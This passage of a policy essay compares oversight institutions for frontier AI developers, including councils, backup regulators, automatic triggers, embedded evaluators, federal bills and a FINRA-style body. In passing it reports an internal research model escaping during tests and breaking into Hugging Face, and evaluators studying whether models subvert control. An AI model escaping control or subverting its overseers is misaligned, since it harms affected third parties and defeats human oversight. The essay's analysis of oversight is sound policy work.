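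An AI developer could release two or three new models during a 180-day grace period. In any case, FSOC could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are not financial companies. It has an AI working group, whose work it discussed in July. If the group found that a model threatened the banks, FSOC could only ask Congress for a law or advise its members to strengthen the banks.

### The British and EU councils

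Britain's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which Parliament set up inside the Bank of England in 2012, has stronger powers. The governor chairs it, and its members include the head of the FCA, several outside experts and a Treasury official without a vote. The FPC can direct the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority to use tools that Parliament has listed, such as limits on mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes, and they must obey. On other matters it can make recommendations, which the two regulators must either follow or explain why they haven't.

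Even the FPC's recommendations have taken effect quickly. In June 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages, and the limit applied from October. The FPC can move faster when it acts alone. It sets the extra capital banks must hold against a downturn, and on 11 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it cut that requirement from 1% to zero with immediate effect.

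The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can only warn and recommend. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. Nearly three years later it decided that six of them had not done enough, and sent them formal recommendations that they had to either follow or explain why they hadn't. National governments guard their control over mortgage policy, so EU members would probably not have agreed to a board that could give them orders.

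The FPC's directions work because the regulators who receive them already have authority over banks. If Britain created a similar AI committee today, it would have nobody to direct, since no British regulator can order a developer to hold back a model. Parliament would have to create that authority first, and could then list the measures the committee may order, such as a short delay to a release or an extra round of outside testing. The design would fit the EU better, because the Commission already has power over models on the market.

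### Are councils too slow and too political?

FSOC's record supports both complaints. Its 15 members tend to act by consensus, which can limit them to what the most reluctant member will accept. Since 2020, smaller groups of members have dealt with several risks outside the council, presumably because that was easier. Because the Treasury Secretary sets the agenda, priorities change with elections. FSOC made climate risk a major subject under Janet Yellen and disbanded its climate committees under Bessent. The Treasury also planned to cut staff from 196 to 72 in one year at the research office that supplies FSOC's data.

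Defenders reply that a council keeps specialists in charge of their own subjects. The best evidence for this comes from FSOC's lesser-known power to designate payment and clearing systems. It designated eight in 2012, including the Options Clearing Corporation, and all eight still have that status. They kept their existing regulators, who applied stricter versions of familiar rules, whereas the insurers were to get a new supervisor that specialised in banks. Council members with different backgrounds may also notice dangers that a single agency with one outlook could miss.

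The reply is convincing for uses of AI, where a council could help a hospital regulator and a bank regulator spot a common flaw. It is much weaker for a dangerous model that its developer has not released, since none of the sectoral regulators has special expertise in such models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force already coordinates agencies in roughly this way. Like FSOC, it depends on powers its members may not have.

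### Backup authority

Councils depend on persuasion, or on members that already have power. Backup authority lets a second regulator examine a firm, or act against it, when the primary regulator does not. The details vary a good deal:

| Backup regulator | What triggers the power | Can the primary regulator block it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC, for banks that other agencies supervise | A written recommendation, then up to 60 days without acceptable action | No, but the FDIC's board must approve, and the heads of other agencies sit on it |
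| US bank regulators, for large banks that break consumer law | A written recommendation to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then 120 days without a case | No |
| EPA, for drinking water in states that run their own programmes | Notice of a violation, then 30 days without proper state enforcement | No, and the EPA must then act |
| ECB, for smaller eurozone banks | The ECB's own judgment that consistent supervision requires it | No, though the ECB must consult the national supervisor |

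The third column matters most when the two regulators disagree, as they did over Washington Mutual. The ECB's power is stronger than the FDIC's because the ECB settles any dispute itself. The ECB used this power in March 2019, when it took over supervision of PNB Banka at the request of Latvia's regulator. It declared the bank failing that August. But that handover was easy because both regulators wanted it.

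Backup powers often go unused. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve has never used its emergency power to override the regulators of payment and clearing systems, or its powers to restrict or break up a large bank that FSOC considers a grave threat. The threat of intervention may be enough to keep primary regulators alert, or officials may dislike confronting colleagues. We can't tell which from the record, but the Washington Mutual case suggests that reluctance to confront colleagues is at least sometimes the reason.

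Waiting periods also make most of these powers unsuitable for fast risks. Suppose a primary AI regulator acts on a known danger with probability 0.7, and a backup regulator acts half the time when the primary has not. For a slow harm, the backup raises the chance of action from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Now suppose the backup must wait 60 days and the harm takes 30 days on average to occur. The chance that the harm has not happened by then is e^(−60/30), or about 14%, so the backup adds about 2 percentage points instead of 15.

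A backup power for AI would therefore need a waiting period of hours or days, and it could not depend on a vote by people who work for the primary regulator. Congress could, for example, create a federal AI regulator and let a state attorney general seek a temporary court order against a model if the regulator did not respond to a documented warning within 72 hours. The court would settle disputes, which would protect developers from a rash attorney general. But an attorney general's office without technical staff could hardly judge whether the warning was right, and 50 states with this power might issue contradictory orders. Congress could reduce that second risk by giving the power to only one or two offices.

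### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger requires action without anyone having to be persuaded first. American banking has used one since 1991. As a bank's capital falls through set levels, its regulator must impose tighter restrictions and, at the lowest level, generally close the bank within 90 days. But a trigger responds only to what it measures, and Washington Mutual's capital never fell far enough to set one off before the bank failed.

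Mehta proposes a system for frontier AI that borrows from bank regulation and covers models that developers use internally.

#### How reports would travel

Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report four kinds of finding to a government coordinator: dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches, and failures of alignment such as hidden backdoors. In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them. The coordinator would sort them by severity and send each to a working group for cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, with steps such as cutting a model off from the network, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

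The coordinator would also look for the same problem at several companies at once, a pattern that no single developer could see.

#### Effective compute-at-risk

A separate set of measurements would decide how strict the precautions should be. The main one estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective amount of computation used in training. Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far.

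Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. About 400 researchers use it, and other systems depend on code it writes, so its reach is 0.15. The result is

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The company in the example has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so its autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The system uses these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the company's incomplete disclosure puts the agent in that tier. This gives developers a good reason to disclose more.

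Two other measurements can tighten the precautions further. The first counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, and discounts hours by testers who depend on the developer or have limited access. The example has 1,680 hours of testing, but only 588 count toward the minimum of 1,000. The second measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

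Mehta calls the resulting precautions buffers, after the capital buffers that banks hold. The agent would lose most of its outbound network access and its ability to feed code into other systems, at least until an independent audit. The company could not give it more users or tools and would have to pay for more outside testing. Buffers would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced unusually fast and relax when progress slowed.

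#### Weaknesses

Mehta identifies seven ways the system could fail:

- the industry could capture the regulator;
- the government could misuse the reports to spy on or coerce companies;
- compliance costs could favour large developers;
- work could move to countries with weaker rules;
- strict rules could slow useful research or drive it underground;
- companies could race to pass a milestone before stricter rules applied;
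- companies could improve their scores without reducing the danger.

Banks have often caused the last problem by choosing flattering assumptions in their risk models. Mehta borrows a remedy from banking, which is to make companies publish a score calculated from standard tables next to their own. Mehta also suggests legal limits on how officials may use the reports, and an expiry date for the whole system, to guard against government abuse. The risk of abuse deserves at least as much attention as capture, after a year in which Washington pressed two developers with little public explanation.

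Another problem with the formula is that it measures autonomy against the current frontier. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the example agent's autonomy score would halve and its cautious value would drop to about 3.2 × 10²⁵. It would then leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it adjusts as the industry advances. A moving scale makes sense for deciding where officials should look first, but a fixed scale would be safer for deciding when a model must be disconnected.

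None of the numbers comes from real calibration. Mehta presents the thresholds as illustrations for a pilot to test, and acknowledges the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance. The pilot would be voluntary, and neither of its proposed American hosts could enforce it, so a trigger would bind a company only as long as the company agreed. The pilot could still show whether different evaluators give the same model similar scores, which a legislature ought to know before it attaches legal consequences to those scores.

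### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

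The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and selected tests |
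| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions of confidential material, and restrictions on using what staff say | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes METR's terms and two lower tiers for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies had still been seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions.

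According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

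Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and promises to publish which requests OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other critics said that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company sets different terms for each assessor.

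Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators keep permanently inside large banks. The comparison works for visibility, but METR reports to the public, while a bank examiner reports to an agency that can issue orders. Transluce's position at OpenAI is closer to the FDIC examiner's at Washington Mutual, who needed another body's permission to see the files. Even Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

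Publishing an embarrassing report might still worry customers or investors, and a company that ignored the report would look bad after an accident. The report might also help a public body that does have power. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Evidence about internal-only models would be valuable in such a case, but Transluce may not publish it.

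Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require evaluators to send the same document, in confidence, to a regulator that must reply by a deadline. As with AISI, the law would have to make access compulsory, or companies would have a reason to show evaluators less. It would also have to decide who pays, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

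## Putting visibility and authority in one body

Duties to reply, councils and backup powers all depend on a warning reaching somebody else. Legislators could avoid this dependence by giving one institution both the information and the power to act on it. In the second half of 2026, American politicians and AI companies produced several plans for such an institution. Most would either create a regulator in the Commerce Department or have the industry fund its own regulator under a government supervisor.

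### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for experts to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan outlined a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act followed in the same week in December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

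| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Internal use | Companies' safety frameworks and emergency orders cover it | The approval comes before release | Evaluators test a model before internal use |
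| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER column mostly reflects the July text, because Trahan had released only a summary of the revision by late November.

#### What FRONTIER would add to the state laws

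The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses much of the vocabulary of California's law but defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The definition includes losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, and any theft of its weights. The regulator would therefore hear about near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes FRONTIER as a visibility bill "with a big stick attached" and says developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

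The bill also covers some companies that the state laws miss. It defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The states use only a revenue threshold, set at $500 million a year, so a startup that spends billions before it sells much could avoid their stricter duties.

Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, as Illinois will require. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. That would fill a gap in the Illinois audits, which check only compliance. But the verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh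 faster drug discovery against a small chance of many deaths, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

Using private verifiers separates the people who study a company from the official who can stop it. The July text partly makes up for this by giving verifiers a reason to report problems. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified do not manage catastrophic risk acceptably, unless the verifier shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

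The policy newsletter Policy Gradients supports this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets Commerce intervene only in emergencies. How often Commerce could intervene depends on the meaning of "imminent". The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and it defines a catastrophic risk, much as California's law does, as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act as soon as the risk exists, even if the harm might be years away. A court might well read the word more narrowly, and a developer could test this because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) provides for a hearing and court review. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when Commerce restricted Fable 5 under export law.

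*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the July bill does to set up that office. The bill's definitions provide for the Commerce Secretary to appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. Within 180 days, that official must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment. That schedule would be demanding even for an office that already had staff.

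#### Would any of them have stopped OpenAI's research model?

No public body had a clear power to switch off the model that broke into Hugging Face. An approval requirement at release, like the one in MONITOR, would not have applied, because OpenAI used the model only internally.

Under FRONTIER, OpenAI would have had to report losing control, and the Secretary could have suspended internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be a big improvement on the law in July 2026. But OpenAI's engineers saw strange traffic in May and did not understand it until July, so a suspension order would probably have come after the break-in.

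Evaluators inside the company, as SAFE proposes, might have asked about the traffic sooner. The bill's requirement to test models before internal deployment would have helped less, since the agents escaped during tests. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities must also make the tests safe.

SAFE goes further than the other bills on internal research. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what inputs the developer uses to build models, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator.

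SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If a new model replaces the last one every two or three months, as Andrew Bailey told British MPs, developers would go through six to nine generations in that time. And if the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would spend those 18 months with authority but little visibility, relying on whatever companies, CAISI or the press revealed.

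#### When the tester runs out of time

A deadline can also weaken a testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a framework under which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block the release. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer can go ahead, so the requirement's effectiveness depends on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

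Suppose CAISI has one team that needs six weeks to evaluate each model, so it can complete at most eight evaluations a year. If developers submit 12 models, at least four will be released without a finished evaluation, and a developer might time its release for a busy month. Under a licensing system, those four models would have to wait, and their developers would press CAISI to hurry. Either way, Congress would have to fund enough testers, and that funding matters at least as much as the wording of CAISI's authority.

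#### An official or a judge?

In October Anthropic privately offered lawmakers its own draft of an AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that, under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The draft would explicitly bar every other federal department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

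Requiring a judge has advantages after the events of June. The government would have to show evidence, and a president could not remove a model merely for giving unwelcome answers. Judges can also act quickly when they have to. But in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The main reason to take this seriously is the ban on other agencies. The government now has several awkward tools, such as export controls, and under the draft it would have only one, though a better one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

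Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and government authority to block unsafe models. The outline also suggests that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. This would help any regulator by giving its orders time to take effect.

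#### The chances of passage

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to hold hearings and pass a bill through the House, but short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto from a president who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

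Congress is divided much as the agencies are. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Freeman and Rossi traced many divided powers to this kind of rivalry, so a bill that starts with one regulator could easily have several by the time it passes.

### An industry body with a government supervisor

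American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises and can overrule it. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. These bodies are called supervised self-regulatory organisations. The term "self-regulatory" is a little misleading, because firms have to join and the rules have the force of law.

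*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how quickly this idea spread. Mark Thomas proposed it in April, and Google published a version in June. In July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

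In Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Until then, a developer could decline the tests, as it can with CAISI.

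#### How Thomas would build it

Thomas fills in most of the details that the other proposals leave open:

- *Membership.* Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations must join. Foreign developers must follow the rules but get no vote. The supervisor can change the threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves.
- *Board.* Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers elect the industry members, while a new independent member needs majority support from both groups. FINRA currently has 12 public and 10 industry members.
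- *Rules.* The organisation's technical staff draft them, and the supervisor must approve them. The supervisor can also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the organisation does not respond adequately.
- *Enforcement.* Examiners audit developers from the selection of training data onwards. Models must pass safety tests before deployment, including those for internal use only. A developer can appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.
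- *Money.* A charge on companies that sell computing power pays for everything, so no single developer can threaten to withhold funds.

The case for an industry body over an ordinary agency is mainly practical. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress does not let agencies pay civil servants. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would cover ten of them. An industry body can also write rules faster and draw on knowledge that officials lack. Congress could in principle give a public regulator the same freedoms, as Thomas concedes, but it never has.

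A full version of such a body needs a statute. Thomas suggests that, until Congress passes one, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and agencies could buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. The purchasing rule would give developers a commercial reason to take part, though a company could still leave the agreement.

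#### Where a new gap could open

Thomas's design divides enforcement by severity. The industry body handles examinations and lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor handles only major violations that call for a large fine or the suspension of a model already in use. The industry body's examiners, who have the best view of a danger, would then have to hand the worst cases to the supervisor.

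Suppose the body's examiners discover that a widely used model can help design a pathogen. If the SEC is the supervisor, as in the reported Bessent plan, it has the power to act. But Thomas points out that it has neither the technical expertise nor the security-clearance system to evaluate biological or cyber threats, so it would have to ask CAISI or an intelligence agency what the finding meant. The warning would then need two successful handovers before anyone could act on it. If each succeeds with probability 0.6, the illustrative figure used earlier for a referral, both succeed 36% of the time.

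Thomas would avoid this by taking CAISI's model testing and interagency work out of the standards institute and building them into a supervisor within the Commerce Department. That seems clearly better than using the SEC, because the supervisor could test models itself, check what the industry body told it, and act directly if the body was slow. But it would take longer to set up, and Commerce traditionally promotes the industries it would be regulating.

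#### What became of the White House plan

In July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the Bessent plan. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a Treasury proposal for a supervisor that would report to a Treasury official, so by mid-September the plan had either changed or been joined by a competing proposal. Moving the supervisor from the SEC to the Treasury would not fix the shortage of technical staff.

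Later that month President Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left room for future regulation. It is unclear whether the White House has dropped the FINRA idea or is waiting to see how the accord works. In early December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could one day answer to a FINRA-style body, but auditors hired under a voluntary accord cannot suspend a model.

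### Supervision by people with discretion

A new institution could check developers against fixed rules, or give its staff broad access and let them decide what needs attention. Wills favours the second approach, discretionary supervision, for frontier AI, but argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use it only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work.

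Frontier AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. Detailed rules go out of date within months, and liability applies only after a catastrophe, when the damages would be more than the company could ever pay. Discretion could have helped with the strange traffic at OpenAI. It would have been hard to write a rule in advance that identified those messages as a problem, but an on-site supervisor could have asked about them and requested a pause the same day.

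It is much less certain that supervision could work. The Office of Thrift Supervision had examiners inside Washington Mutual and found more than 500 serious deficiencies, but used its discretion to be patient. Discretion helps only if supervisors can recognise a danger and are willing to upset the company. Bank supervisors can compare a bank with others that failed over past decades, while AI supervisors would have almost no history to learn from.

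Of the three bills, SAFE comes closest to this approach because it combines on-site evaluators with emergency orders. FRONTIER relies more on documents and licensed verifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators in their offices. These evaluators might move into such a role more easily than officials with no experience of AI companies, provided they no longer depended on the companies' permission.

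### The objections to a single body

#### The industry would run it

MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff rejects relying on companies' promises because of "too much profit motive" and the pressure to keep up with competitors. Voluntary restraint is hard to sustain because a careful company loses ground to less careful competitors. Compulsory rules largely solve this problem, even if an industry body writes them, because they bind every developer. They are less effective against the profit motive, since all the body's members share it and might prefer weak rules.

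Thomas thinks rivalry would help, because each developer finds some rules easier to follow than its competitors do and will want those rules enforced. That may be true of a rule that one company already meets, but it is less convincing for limits on the speed of AI research, which would burden every leading developer. An independent majority on the board is a better protection, though Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire their own interests in the industry.

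They compare evaluators paid by the AI companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated. They propose separating three jobs. Only neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe". Industry would pay for shared testing infrastructure. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND together with a civil-rights group, would conduct the evaluations. Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

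This would make the findings more trustworthy, but none of the three jobs includes ordering a company to stop. The design will produce excellent visibility but no authority unless it is tied to a regulator with that power. The separation is compatible with a single regulator, as long as the regulator receives every finding directly and can ask the evaluators for more.

#### The president would control it

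In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss the leaders of previously independent agencies. Gadinis argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. Its head could lose the job for restricting a company the president liked, or for refusing to restrict one the president disliked.

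Gadinis would therefore create an independent standards board, with auditors to check that companies follow its standards. He points out that companies already have serious internal controls. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders lack independent confirmation that such processes happen.

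His model is international accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a standards committee that was for years a kind of club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a new board, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

The history also shows the idea's limits. The club reformed because a public regulator could withhold something it wanted, and the standards bind companies because governments require them. An AI standards board would also need a government behind it, so it would again depend on the president. Nor could it give an order on the day a model escaped. Accounting standards don't require that power, because accounts cover a finished year and a company can correct them later.

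Thomas accepts Gadinis's premise about *Slaughter* but would give independence to the industry body, whose board members the president could not remove. To restrain the supervisor, a statute would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules and require public comment, stated reasons and court review. These protections restrain a president who does too much but do little about one who refuses to use the supervisor's power to suspend a model, because the independent board has only the lighter sanctions. If Congress worries more about inaction, it should let the board order at least a short suspension, which the supervisor could overturn only publicly.

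#### Nobody would catch its mistakes

If a single regulator misses a danger or decides to ignore it, nobody else may be in a position to act. Britain's Financial Services Authority and America's Office of Thrift Supervision both had the necessary powers and still failed. The risk is greater for AI because one regulator would probably train most of the country's experts, who might then share its blind spots.

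In June, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan anticipated this objection in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which covers an earlier draft of FRONTIER. The FAQ proposes letting state attorneys general choose to receive all the confidential reports and share enforcement with the federal Attorney General, so that the federal government is not "a single point of failure". The July text kept an option for attorneys general to receive reports and referrals. Companies would have one set of federal rules, which more than one office could enforce.

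The revised bill's treatment of state law gives further protection. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the November revision would instead set a minimum and let more protective state laws survive. Which law is more protective is sometimes unclear, since a state might have a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

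Several enforcers would protect the public better if at least one of them had its own source of information, such as a direct reporting line for employees of AI companies.

#### Its findings would be secret, and its tests unreliable

A test that shows how a model breaks into power stations would produce national secrets, unlike a brokerage examination. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it kept all its work secret, the public could not judge it, and security agencies might gradually take the body over. But the country might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary if the body avoided classified subjects.

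They propose setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A regulator should also have enough staff cleared to read the classified details before the need arises. Otherwise, secrecy rules would separate the staff who can see those details from the officials with authority to act on them, even within the same regulator.

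The tests are a harder problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe the science of measuring frontier models as immature. Models reach the top of the scale on existing tests, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer modifies the system. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model at one point in time.

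Unreliable tests also affect how a regulator should use a stop power. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 model versions are seriously dangerous, and that a test detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous versions and 49 safe ones, so only about 27% of the flagged versions would be dangerous. Banning a model outright on that evidence would usually be a mistake.

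A short pause is much easier to justify. If a second test is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, about 16 dangerous versions and two or three safe ones would fail both tests, so about 87% of the versions still flagged would be dangerous. The regulator could hold all 67 versions for a few days and then release most of them. This works only if the law allows a temporary hold on weaker evidence than a permanent ban, and if the second team does not just repeat the first team's test.
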